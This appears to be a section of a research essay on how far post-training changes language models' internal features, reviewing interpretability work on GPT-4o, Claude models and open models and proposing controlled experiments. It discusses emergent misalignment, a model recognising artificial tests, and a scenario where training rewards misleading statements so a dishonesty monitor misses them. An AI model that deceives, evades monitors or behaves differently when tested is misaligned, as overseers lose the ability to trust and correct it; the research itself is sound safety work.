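Most of the evidence that on-policy reinforcement learning changes little comes from Qwen2.5. The ORZ models and both 32B models that Meng and colleagues studied started from it. In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, Qwen2.5 was also the model that needed to learn least and the only one that didn't drift. The instruction-like text in its pretraining data may have reduced how much reinforcement learning needed to change. Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach abilities that the base model lacks, but frontier developers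 do apply it to tasks that their base models can't yet do.

The training runs in these studies are also much smaller than those at frontier laboratories, such as the Grok 4 run mentioned earlier. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the only very large model studied, and the only measurement of it is a count of unchanged weights. The feature and steering studies stop at 32 billion parameters. Venhoff and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens, and Sullivan and Koller limited them to 256, while current models work on some tasks for hours. Both papers that tracked the number of changed weights during training found that it grew. None of the studies followed a feature dictionary through a long run.

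Current developers rarely use reinforcement learning alone. OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 both had extensive SFT before reinforcement learning, so QwQ-32B is closer to current practice than the ORZ models are. Steering QwQ-32B's base model recovered 14% to 29% of QwQ-32B's improvement over that base.

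## Evidence from inside frontier models

Outsiders can't run any of these tests on the strongest models because the weights are private. They learn about these models' internals from the developers' publications, most of which address a safety question and provide only incidental evidence about how much post-training changes them.

A developer can keep an old monitor only if a tool built on the base model still works on the final one. Few of the published tests took a tool from the base model and applied it to the final one.

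| Model | Tool | Where the tool came from | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Dictionary of 2.1 million features | Activations on pretraining text, probably the base model's | The post-trained model, before and after further fine-tuning |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Dictionary | A snapshot from partway through post-training | An early post-training snapshot and the final model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 emotion directions | The final model | The base model and the final model |
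| Gemma 2 27B | Directions that separate personas | Each version separately | The two sets compared with each other |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Dictionary | A snapshot from post-training | Various early versions of the model |

### A dictionary for GPT-4o

Training a model on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on several sets of about 6,000 requests paired with wrong answers. After training on bad car maintenance advice, one version told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

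They trained their dictionary at the model's middle layer, on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining. They then applied it to the post-trained GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions. They picked the 1,000 features whose average strength on 44 test prompts rose most after fine-tuning, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the malicious behaviour. Adding one of the ten to ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned version suppressed them.

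Wang and colleagues call the most powerful of the ten the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining documents, it activates mostly on quotations from morally questionable characters. The change in its strength perfectly separated the misaligned versions from the aligned ones. Its strength also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on the test for misalignment.

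Steering depends on the later layers, so post-training seems to have preserved how GPT-4o's later layers use these ten features. But the search was designed to find features that work, and it could have succeeded even if post-training had made half the dictionary useless, because the other half would still have contained about a million features. The result therefore shows that a dictionary of this kind can be useful on a frontier model, but not how much of it transferred.

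The experiment also compared two models that had both been through GPT-4o's full post-training and differed only by a short extra round of training. Wang and colleagues therefore expected the models' internals to be similar, and they warn that longer and broader training might require crosscoders instead.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a written example. Since this was enough to produce broad misalignment, they suggest that the training may have drawn on a representation the model already had. Some of the resulting models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning. However, the dictionary results are for GPT-4o, so the evidence from o3-mini is only about behaviour.

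### Claude Sonnet 4.5 during post-training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the most detailed public account of how a frontier model's features change during post-training. Anthropic trained a dictionary of features on the middle layer of a snapshot from partway through post-training. The dictionary has at least one million entries, judging by its feature numbers. Anthropic used it to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model and ranked the features by how much their average strength had changed.

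| Test text | Notable changes from the early snapshot to the final model |
|---|---|
| Invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave | "Fake or suspicious content" rose most; features for harmful AI personas with a mystical tone and for jailbreaks about misaligned AIs fell |
| Blackmail scenarios | "Machine-generated text" rose most, followed by "rationalism and AI safety" |
| Prompts that invite flattery | Features for factual explanation rose |
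| Questions about the model's opinions | "AI self-reflection" fell most |
| Ordinary chat questions | Large changes, mostly in features for the format of the conversation |
| Pretraining documents | Minimal change |

Anthropic concludes that the model could probably recognise artificial tests near the start of post-training, and that this recognition later became more prominent. Among the features that changed, Anthropic found none for deception or secrecy, but it cautions that the analysis was far from conclusive. The invented scenarios in the table's first row closely resembled ones used in training, so the model may have become suspicious of that type of scenario in particular.

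The difference between the last two rows fits the finding that, in Gemma 2 2B, much of chat training's effect occurs at the markers between turns.

Anthropic reports that the dictionary transferred well to other snapshots, meaning its reconstruction error and number of active features stayed stable, but gives no figures. We also can't infer from this how well a dictionary from the base model would have worked. In OLMo and Apertus, most of the measured change came during SFT, the first stage of post-training. Anthropic doesn't say at which stage it saved the early snapshot. If it saved the snapshot after SFT, the comparison missed the period when the internals probably changed most.

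### Emotion concepts in the base and final models

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did compare Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. They had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion $e$ they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions:

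$$v_e = \bar{a}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{a}_{e'}$$

They also removed the directions that explained half the variation in emotionally neutral text. They then used the same 171 vectors as probes on both models. For each prompt, they measured the cosine similarity between each vector and the activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the answer begins.

Probe readings in the base and final models correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on psychologically challenging ones, such as a user who has cut off friends and family in favour of the AI. The base model's readings therefore predict 69% of the variation in the final model's readings on neutral prompts (the square of the correlation), and 45% on the challenging ones, where safety matters most. This was a demanding comparison, though, because the readings were taken where the answer forms, and even in small models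 post-training changes the internals more there than over the user's text.

Post-training raised the readings for emotions such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and lowered those for "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". The changes were similar on neutral and challenging prompts, with a correlation of 0.90.

Post-training could produce this result simply by adding the same vector $\delta$ to the activation at the colon in every conversation. If we ignore changes in the activation's length, the reading for each emotion would then shift in proportion to $v_e \cdot \delta$, regardless of the prompt. The changes on the two kinds of prompt would correlate perfectly, and the observed correlation of 0.90 is close to that. But $\delta$ would not have to represent an emotion. Almost any vector has some component along most of the 171 emotion directions, so an unrelated change, such as one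 in how the model formats its answers, would also raise some readings and lower others.

Sofroniew and colleagues assumed that the vectors mean the same thing in both models, and did not measure whether the directions had changed. The models' answers give this assumption some support. When a user called the AI basically perfect, the base model wrote that it was flattered, while the final model wrote that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable and had lower readings for "happy" and "jubilant".

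The vectors came from the final model and were transferred back to the base model. In small models, dictionaries and activations transferred less well in that direction than from base to chat, which makes the correlations somewhat more impressive. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, states without qualification that the representations are inherited from pretraining. The evidence in the full paper is more indirect. The vectors respond to the emotions of any character, including the user, a fictional person or the assistant, and a model would need such general representations to predict human writing.

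Sofroniew and colleagues also ran some of the probes on transcripts of reinforcement learning tasks from Sonnet 4.5's training. The "unsettled", "paranoid" and "hysterical" vectors activated when the model repeatedly checked its answer in a long chain of reasoning. If those vectors do come from pretraining, this is an example of pretrained features activating in a new context. The researchers chose the more interesting cases from the transcripts with the strongest activations, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

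### Personas in large open models

Researchers have also examined whether a model's representation of the assistant character comes from pretraining. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. They averaged the activations over the answers in which the model had taken on the role, which gave one or two vectors per role. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors varied most.

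In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters to roles like consultant and reviewer, and the model's default behaviour lay near the consultant end. The correlation of the roles' positions along this component was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation in default behaviour minus the average over all fully played roles:

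$$v_{axis} = \bar{a}_{default} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar{a}_r$$

The researchers could compare the whole persona space with a base model only for Gemma 2 27B, because it was the only one of the three models with both base and chat versions openly available. They gave the base model the answers that the chat version had written, repeated the analysis, and found nearly identical components. Anthropic reports in a summary of the work that the axis itself also looked very similar in the base versions of some of the models, where it was already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches.

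The close match is less surprising because both versions of Gemma read the same answers. A pirate's answers differ from a consultant's in vocabulary, tone and content, and any good language model will detect those differences. Averaging over up to 1,200 answers also removes changes that affect only a few tokens. The result shows that the base model can distinguish the assistant's writing from a pirate's along the same directions as the post-trained version, but it is weak evidence of how the base model would behave in a conversation where it writes the answers itself.

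The persona components also explain only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations on answers to ordinary chat requests, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the rest mostly reflects the content and syntax of the answer. Post-training could have changed that larger part a lot without affecting this comparison.

Gemma 2 is also the least informative of the three about today's models, because it predates long RLVR runs. Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, would have been a better test.

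### Later Claude dictionaries

Anthropic again used a post-trained snapshot for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the model's system card, the dictionary came from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Anthropic used the model's internal activations to monitor its reinforcement learning transcripts on a large scale, flagging those in which a feature was unusually strong. One feature, labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", fired when the model, unable to delete some files, proposed emptying them instead.

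Even if the transfer gap were tiny, it would make sense to train the dictionary on a model close to the one under study, and a later snapshot also has any features that the model needs for tools and long tasks. The choice of a post-trained snapshot therefore doesn't mean that a base dictionary would have failed. The success of these dictionaries is also no evidence that base dictionaries would work on Claude, but it does show that features with recognisable human meanings still exist in a model after a great deal of reinforcement learning.

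*White-Box Interpretability* lists as a limitation that a feature's effect can change during post-training. A dictionary could then describe the activations accurately while its users mispredict what the model will do next. The analysis of Mythos Preview shows how this might happen. Features for forbidden actions made the model more likely to take the action at moderate strength but led it to refuse at high strength. If further training strengthened such a feature, a monitor tracking it would report more danger even though the behaviour had become safer.

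### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah, all at Anthropic, use several of these findings to argue that post-training mostly reuses what pretraining built. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting text requires a model of whoever wrote it, and that post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Lindsey also co-wrote the emotion and Assistant Axis papers, so the argument and much of its evidence come from the same small group.

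A strict version of the idea treats training as Bayesian updating. The base model has a probability for each hypothesis $h$ about what kind of character is writing. Training it to give answer $y$ to prompt $x$ then changes the probabilities as follows:

$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(h \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, h)$$

Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the programmer is malicious and 99% that the programmer is honest, and that a malicious programmer is ten times as likely to write a certain kind of flawed code. Each example of that code multiplies the odds of malice by ten. After three examples, the odds have gone from 1:99 to about 10:1, a probability of 91%. The model would behave very differently although it had learned no new concept. It would use the same features, but some would fire more, as the toxic persona feature did in GPT-4o, and others less.

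Marks and colleagues consider this strict version somewhat too strong, but give several reasons to expect reuse in general. A model can simulate characters with different goals and beliefs, and it can adapt this ability to almost any assistant a developer might want. Post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues, and it trains behaviour that a helpful and knowledgeable person could plausibly show. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, also probably tends to modify existing mechanisms before building new ones. They compare this to evolution, which turned one ancestral forelimb into arms, wings and flippers.

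They cite the transfer of dictionaries on small open models as evidence that representations survive post-training. They also mistakenly cite the Sonnet 4.5 system card as a case of transfer from a base model to a post-trained one, but Anthropic's comparison began with a snapshot from post-training. Without the system card, their direct evidence for the transfer of whole dictionaries comes from open models.

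They also report that when Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, it continued the text as if the sentence came from a data file, as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. Much of the original text predictor therefore seems to remain when the chat format is absent.

In another of their experiments, however, post-training changed the model's predictions even for words that someone other than the Assistant would write. The prompt contains a user's message announcing a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the assistant will get a harmless question about dice, and if it lands tails, it will have to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The prompt ends just before the result, still in the user's turn. Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations of the test, the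 base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that some features exist only in post-trained models, and report that these made up less than 1% of features in the work of Minder and colleagues. But the number of such features is a poor measure of their importance, as the effect of chat-specific features on the first words of an answer showed.

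### Does post-training elicit abilities or teach new ones?

Many developers believe that post-training mainly elicits abilities the base model already had. For instance, a base model was trained on good and bad code and can write both, so training it to write good code every time may require little new learning. The more this is true, the more of a post-trained model's computation should come from the base model.

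Marks and colleagues say the question is very poorly understood and cite one study on each side. In 2025, Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data, which suggests that post-training has trouble adding something truly unfamiliar. Donoway and colleagues found the same year that small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

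Both studies are about abilities, so they are only indirect evidence about representations. A new ability doesn't require new features, as the arithmetic model Goat showed, and a failure to learn a cipher might only mean that the training was too short. The chess result is harder to reconcile with the elicitation view, because one clear case of learning from scratch shows that fine-tuning can teach a model something new. But it comes from small models, which have less to elicit.

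Marks and colleagues write that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and that they have not "intuitively found" their theory to predict assistants' behaviour less well as a result. This is an impression from people with unusual access to frontier models, not a measurement of activations. They expect that a massive further increase in post-training would generally make models less similar to their base models.

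They think reuse could fail first where no human character is a useful starting point, as in models that process industrial sensor readings or genomic data, or that directly run equipment in hundreds of factories at once. They also point out an opposite trend, in which text by and about earlier AI assistants enters the pretraining data of later models and gives each new base model a fuller concept of an assistant. The distance between a base model and its final version could therefore stay small even as both move away from ordinary human writing.

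### Inherited features may be easier to find

Marks and colleagues raise an objection to their own evidence. Representations inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those a model learns in post-training. In that case, researchers would mostly find inherited ones, even if post-training had added many others.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 features matter for some behaviour, with 800 inherited from pretraining and 200 new. If researchers can interpret 80% of the inherited features but only 20% of the new ones, they will identify 640 inherited features and 40 new ones. Inherited features would make up 94% of what they found, although the true share is 80%.

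Several methods in this section favour inherited features in this way. Wang and colleagues trained their dictionary on pretraining text. Sofroniew and colleagues started from a list of emotion words, and Lu and colleagues from a list of characters. These methods are unlikely to find a concept that has no human name. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues also found mixed meanings in features exclusive to one model, which hints that new features really are harder to read, although faults in the crosscoder method could explain part of this.

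Reconstruction error avoids some of the problem because it measures everything a dictionary fails to capture, including what no one can interpret, but it can still miss rare features. Anthropic's accounts of Sonnet 4.5 don't give a reconstruction error for the step from the base model to the final one.

### The case that more reinforcement learning will break the pattern

Critics of the extrapolation can accept nearly all of this evidence. They argue that the explanation for reuse applies to imitation but not to reinforcement learning at a large enough scale. In SFT, every example is text that some character could have written, so the model can always fit the data by choosing among characters. Reinforcement learning rewards results, and at first the strategies that earn rewards look like those of a careful and helpful person. With enough optimization, the best strategy may be one that no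 person or fictional character ever used.

In support, they point to reasoning that becomes harder for people to read under heavy reinforcement learning. If training merely selected a more careful character, its reasoning should stay legible. Systems that learn chess and Go through self-play from random weights are a more extreme case. They reach superhuman strength with no human examples, so reinforcement learning can build goal-directed behaviour without pretraining. Marks and colleagues raise this case themselves.

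If there is such a threshold, what happened in 2025 can't show whether reuse will continue or will fail later, when reinforcement learning uses several times as much compute as pretraining. In either case, we would expect little to have changed that year.

The critics' most worrying scenario requires no new features. In it, a model with an honest character goes through a long period of training on difficult tasks, where convenient but misleading statements are occasionally rewarded. Training could gradually weaken the model's "dishonesty" feature on such statements, because the feature interferes with producing them. The feature would keep its old direction and still fire on liars in novels. A base dictionary would reconstruct the activations well, and a probe would pass every test that used ordinary examples of lying, but it would miss the model's own misleading statements, which it was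 meant to detect. The character's goals could shift in a similar way. A model might at first gather information and resources to help the user, and later do so by habit, because tracing each step back to its purpose takes effort and isn't rewarded.

Other critics doubt that the persona account predicts much. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers rather than malicious ones, so advocates could have explained the result just as easily if training on such code had left models otherwise harmless. Advocates reply that the training examples look deliberately harmful, and that the theory predicts only a rise in malice compared with the model before fine-tuning. In the Bayesian formula, malice becomes more probable whenever malicious authors are more likely than others to write such code, however rare those authors are. That answers the specific complaint, but most of the evidence is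 still results that people explained after seeing them, which is a weak basis for predicting the effects of training at a scale nobody has examined.

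## Experiments that would settle the question

Nobody has yet post-trained one base model by several different amounts, with everything else held fixed, and tested at each amount whether tools built on the base model still work. The released checkpoints from successive post-training stages come closest, but they differ in several ways at once. A controlled series would change one factor at a time, and a university group could already run most of it on a small model.

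### One base model, varying amounts of training

| What varies | Amounts | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers from a model of similar strength | 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens | Pool of prompts, batch size, shape of the learning-rate schedule |
| Distillation, i.e. SFT on answers from a much stronger reasoning model | The same four amounts | The same prompts and settings |
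| RLVR | 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps | Starting checkpoint, problems, learning rate |

The answers of similar strength could come from the developer's own chat version of the model, since nobody has 10 billion tokens of human-written answers. One set of RLVR runs should start from the checkpoint with 1 billion tokens of SFT, and another from the base model. The runs from the base model would show whether SFT changes a model most because of what it teaches or because it usually comes first.

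Each amount of SFT needs its own training run. In the OLMo 2 recipe, the learning rate falls to zero by the end of SFT, so the last updates are tiny and any measurement taken along a single run will level off, whether or not the model had more to learn. Banaei and colleagues found a similar problem in mid-training. Documents they inserted early at first left traces about four times as large as those inserted late, because the learning rate was higher early on. The model then lost most of the early traces, so the two sets of traces were nearly equal in the finished model, which made it look as if it had forgotten nothing.

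RLVR is easier in this respect because the same recipe holds its learning rate constant, so checkpoints from one long run are enough. But in a long run, the model can run out of problems it can still learn from. The last RLVR stage that Banaei and colleagues ran had 7,499 prompts and used 48 per step, so its 2,604 steps went through them about 17 times. A run of 10,000 steps needs a larger and harder pool of prompts. Researchers should also report how many problems still produced a mix of right and wrong answers, since the model learns nothing from the rest.

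### What to measure at each amount

**Frozen probes.** Researchers would train probes for several properties on the base model and freeze them. At each amount of post-training, they would compare the frozen probes with probes refitted on the new checkpoint. Duan's protocol is a good starting point. It uses five probes per property, each trained on a different subset of the labels, excludes probes with an AUC below 0.75 on the base model, and defines a serious drop in advance.

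Duan also used unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the updated model's activations back to the original model's. With this map, the old probes recovered in all 111 cases that needed repair, while maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made them worse. Comparing the scores of the frozen, realigned and refitted probes would help show whether information has moved or been lost.

Some of the properties have to be difficult to probe, because 89% of the probe scores in Laubrock's transfer tests on the textbook summaries were at the maximum. The measurements should also cover the model's own answers, where the AUC of Duan's probes fell by 0.082 after an update, compared with 0.030 on prompts.

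**Dictionaries.** Researchers would train a new dictionary on the checkpoint for each amount of post-training. They would then compute the transfer gap between that dictionary and the base model's, separately for the user's text, the markers between turns and the answer.

**New features.** A count of features exclusive to one model is weak evidence until each feature has passed a causal test. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) built a crosscoder that reserves part of its dictionary for each model. On simulated data, where the exclusive concepts were known, it found more of them than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. Because the researchers choose the size of the reserved part (5% in one of their dictionaries), the number of features in it doesn't measure how much the models differ.

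Their causal test fits a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and uses it to carry a feature's direction across. They then steer both models along that direction, and a judge model rates how similar the effects are. For a base model and its chat version this would need a change, because the two write so differently that a judge could rate almost any pair of answers as dissimilar. A better comparison uses next-token predictions on the same text:

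$$r_j = \mathrm{corr}\big(\Delta \ell_j^{chat},\, \Delta \ell_j^{base}\big)$$

Here $\Delta \ell_j$ is the change in the log probabilities of the next token when researchers add feature $j$. A feature would count as a candidate if $r_j$ is close to zero and adding the feature moves the chat model's predictions more than adding a random direction of the same length. Researchers would then use Minder and colleagues' fit to check whether the direction is already present in the base model's activations. If it is, the readout has changed; otherwise, the feature is probably new.

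The pipeline also needs a test on known cases. Running it on two models that should not differ measures its false positive count, and running it after training a few narrow traits into the chat model shows how many real differences it misses.

Researchers would record the probe's score and the model's preference between the possible answers for each test item, then correlate the two. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests of OLMo 2 7B, the rank correlation rose from 0.367 to 0.667 over the post-training stages.

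A low correlation doesn't show where the information went, so researchers should also train a second decoder to predict the right answer from the model's answer scores alone. If it does as well as a probe on the internal state, the information reached the output and the model ranked the answers badly. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this on a late pretraining checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. They found no detectable difference between the two decoders on the 193 trials the model got wrong, although each decoder had only 20 training examples per class.

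Researchers should report all four measurements for individual probes and features as well as on average, because an average can stay the same while the individual results change. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, most of the average effect remained after post-training, but the effects on individual documents before and after post-training correlated at only 0.32.

### Controls

Any further training changes a model's internals, including training on more web pages. The most important control is therefore to continue pretraining on the same four amounts of ordinary text, with the same learning-rate schedule as SFT. Only change beyond what this control produces is an effect of post-training.

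*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) is a partial precedent. It trained probes on early pretraining checkpoints to predict a model's benchmark performance, then applied them to later checkpoints. A probe from step 400,000 of Apertus 8B still reached an AUC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. On OLMo 3, a different kind of probe fell from 0.67 to 0.56. So a probe can become less predictive even without post-training, and how fast this happens depends on the probe.

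The series also needs a base model trained on few instructions. The simplest choice is the checkpoint from before mid-training, but it also lacks the mathematics and other selected text that mid-training adds. Rerunning mid-training with ordinary documents in place of the instructions and worked solutions would be a cleaner test. Banaei and colleagues showed that this kind of substitution works by reconstructing the official data order for OLMo 2 1B and replacing 0.2% of the data.

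The base and post-trained models must read identical tokens, and every dictionary must train on the same mixture of web pages and conversations. These dictionaries would include the base-model one that Galichin and colleagues' comparison lacked. Each question also needs more than one wording. When Laubrock moved the question in front of the text, the measured effect of post-training shifted by an average of 0.30 in $d'$, while the effects averaged only 0.43 in size.

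### How much two dictionaries differ on the same model

Unmatched features are weak evidence that post-training changed a model, because two dictionaries trained on the same model also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. On Llama 3 8B, just 30% of the features matched.

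Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that writes it back into the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for each kind of vector. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% of features were shared.

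A comparison of a base model with its chat version should therefore start from this baseline. If $m$ is the share of features that match, the useful quantity is

$$\text{excess mismatch} = 1 - \frac{m(\text{base},\, \text{chat})}{m(\text{base},\, \text{base}')}$$

where base and base′ are two dictionaries trained on the base model with different seeds. With invented numbers, a match of 27% between base and chat looks like a transformation, since 73% of features have no partner. Against a seed baseline of 30%, the excess mismatch is only 10%.

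Each study has to measure the baseline for its own dictionaries rather than reuse the 30%. That figure comes from a dictionary of 131,000 features on the output of a feedforward layer, whereas most of the studies discussed so far used the residual stream. Paulo and Belrose found fewer matches in wider dictionaries and in those with more features active at once, and more matches after longer training. The older kind of dictionary, which penalises the total strength of the features, was more stable than the kind that keeps only the strongest features.

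Dictionaries trained from the same seed can agree simply because they share a starting point, so using one seed for both models would not solve the problem. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope collection started from one seed. They suspect that the shared seed explains another group's success in matching features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2.

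Using more dictionaries per model helps. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, reported in an earlier post that 47% of one dictionary's features had no match in a second, and that adding a third reduced the unmatched share to 35%. Matching two dictionaries of 131,000 features took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory. Paulo and Belrose found that taking each feature's nearest neighbour gives almost the same share with much less time and memory.

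One-to-one matching is also too strict, because a feature in one dictionary may correspond to a mixture of several in the other. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) studied maps of how features at one layer influence features at another, and tested how well one dictionary's map could be rebuilt from a second dictionary trained with a different seed. Matching features one to one gave a reconstruction score of 0.22. Matching each feature to a combination of a few from the other dictionary raised the score to 0.57.

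The baseline is weakest for rare features, which matter most here because a narrow behaviour added by post-training would probably show up as one. The features that fired least often were the ones with no match in any other dictionary. For rare features, the causal test is better evidence than any count of matches.

### What three hypotheses predict

| As training grows tenfold at a time | Change levels off early | Change grows with training | Representations stay, readout changes |
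|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probes on the user's text | Lose some accuracy, then hold steady | Lose more at every amount | Lose almost nothing |
| Frozen probes where the answer forms | Lose accuracy, then hold steady | Lose more at every amount | May keep losing accuracy |
| Dictionary transfer gap on the user's text | Rises, then stays flat | Rises at every amount | Stays near the continued-pretraining control |
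| New features that pass the causal test | Nearly all appear by 100 million tokens | More appear at every amount | Few at any amount; old directions have new effects |
| Agreement between probe and answer | Shifts early, then stays put | Could move either way | Shifts while refitted probes score the same |

To separate the last two hypotheses, it is better to measure the model's internals on the user's text than at the position where the answer forms. A changed readout disturbs the answer position too, so measurements there can't tell the two hypotheses apart.

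Different kinds of training may match different columns. The changes from SFT could level off after a billion tokens while RLVR continued to change the model. That result would be consistent with the stage checkpoints but leave heavily trained reasoning models as an open problem, which is the main reason to vary the amounts of SFT and RLVR separately. In a fourth possible outcome, continued pretraining affects the tools as much as post-training does. Any further training would then make a tool less reliable, and the total amount of training since the tool was built would matter more than whether the model is a base or chat model.

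### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this table are invented. They are transfer gaps in percentage points of unexplained variance, after subtracting the continued-pretraining control.

| SFT tokens | True gap if change levels off | True gap if change grows steadily | One noisy measurement of steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 100 million | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
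| 1 billion | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 10 billion | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Both true curves end at 4.0, so a study that compared only the base model with the final model would get the same result in either case. At 100 billion tokens, however, the gap between the two models would still be about 4.0 if change has levelled off, but 5.0 if it grows by a point with every tenfold increase in tokens.

The last step, from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens, gives the most direct evidence. Over that step, the gap rises by 0.1 points if it is leveling off and by 1.0 if it is growing steadily. If repeated runs of the same training give gaps with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two such measurements has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, which is nearly as large as the 0.9 points that separate the hypotheses. In the last column, the true growth is steady but the measured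 gap rises by only 0.1, as it would under a plateau. With this much noise, steady growth would produce a last step that small about one time in ten.

Repeating the runs reduces errors, but slowly. If researchers call any last step below 0.55 a plateau, they will be wrong about 26% of the time with one run per amount, 14% with three and 6% with six. Testing for a bend across all four points is only slightly more sensitive than looking at the last step. Comparing a single run of 100 billion tokens with one of 1 billion would separate the curves about as well as four or five repeats at 1 billion and 10 billion, but it would take about twice as much compute. Of these options, only the 100-billion-token run could detect growth that starts late.

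Noise on this scale is plausible for probes. When Duan trained the same adapter with three different seeds, the median change in a probe's AUC varied by up to 0.024. Tsatsos's transfer gap on Qwen2.5-14B was 0.025. The two studies used different models and probes, but a gap of that size from a single training run isn't enough to establish a trend.

The choice of axis can also make steady growth look like a plateau. Growth of one point per tenfold increase in tokens appears to flatten when plotted against the plain number of tokens. Chopra's small series is a real example. When the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, the cosine of the feature strengths fell by 0.062 between 400 and 800 examples and by 0.076 between 800 and 1,600, so it wasn't levelling off per doubling. The cosine of the activations fell by only 0.005 and then 0.004, but these tiny changes were hardly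 slowing down either.

### The same series at several sizes

OLMo 2 has 1-, 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, which is enough for a first look at size. With $T$ for the amount of training and $N$ for the number of parameters, researchers could fit the transfer gaps to

$$g(T, N) = a + b \log_{10} T + c \log_{10} N + d\, (\log_{10} T)(\log_{10} N)$$

Each tenfold increase in training then adds $b + d \log_{10} N$ to the gap. A negative $d$ would mean that the gap grows more slowly with training in larger models, which would favor extrapolating from small models to frontier ones. If the gaps level off, the formula is wrong, and the researchers should instead compare where they level off for each model size.

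Model size can also distort these measurements. Larger models usually get wider dictionaries, which match less well across seeds, so a larger model could appear to have changed more only because its dictionary is wider. The seed baseline therefore needs to be measured again at every size. Probes also tend to score higher on larger models, which makes a drop in score harder to detect. Developers use different learning rates at different sizes, so the series should follow one rule for setting them.

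### What is affordable now

Banaei and colleagues ran the whole official post-training recipe for OLMo 2 1B, twice, at a university.

| Stage | Training material | Length | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training (once) | 50 billion tokens | 23,852 updates | 16 A100 GPUs |
| SFT | 861,812 examples, two passes | 13,466 updates | 8 A100 GPUs |
| DPO | 371,767 pairs | 2,905 updates | 8 A100 GPUs |
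| RLVR, each of two stages | 29,689 prompts, then 7,499 | 2,604 steps | 16 A100 GPUs |

At that size, the SFT and distillation rows of the controlled series and the continued-pretraining control, with three runs of each amount, would use about 100 billion tokens in total, twice as many as the mid-training stage. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this would take roughly 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours if the chips run at 40% of their peak speed. Sixteen GPUs would finish it in about a week. Measurement with probes takes even less compute. Ravulapalli and Chadha did all their work on one machine with eight GPUs, and downloading the models took most of the time. Dictionaries take more compute than probes because every checkpoint needs at least one.

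Some of the work may need no training, because Banaei and colleagues plan to release their post-trained models. They also saved checkpoints every 1,000 updates during SFT and every 200 steps during RLVR.

Published recipes are still not fully reliable. The training program ignored one setting in the official mid-training configuration and used a value ten times as large. The learning rates in the names of the developer's RLVR experiments also differ from those in its published commands. For a controlled series, using the same settings in every run matters more than matching the original.

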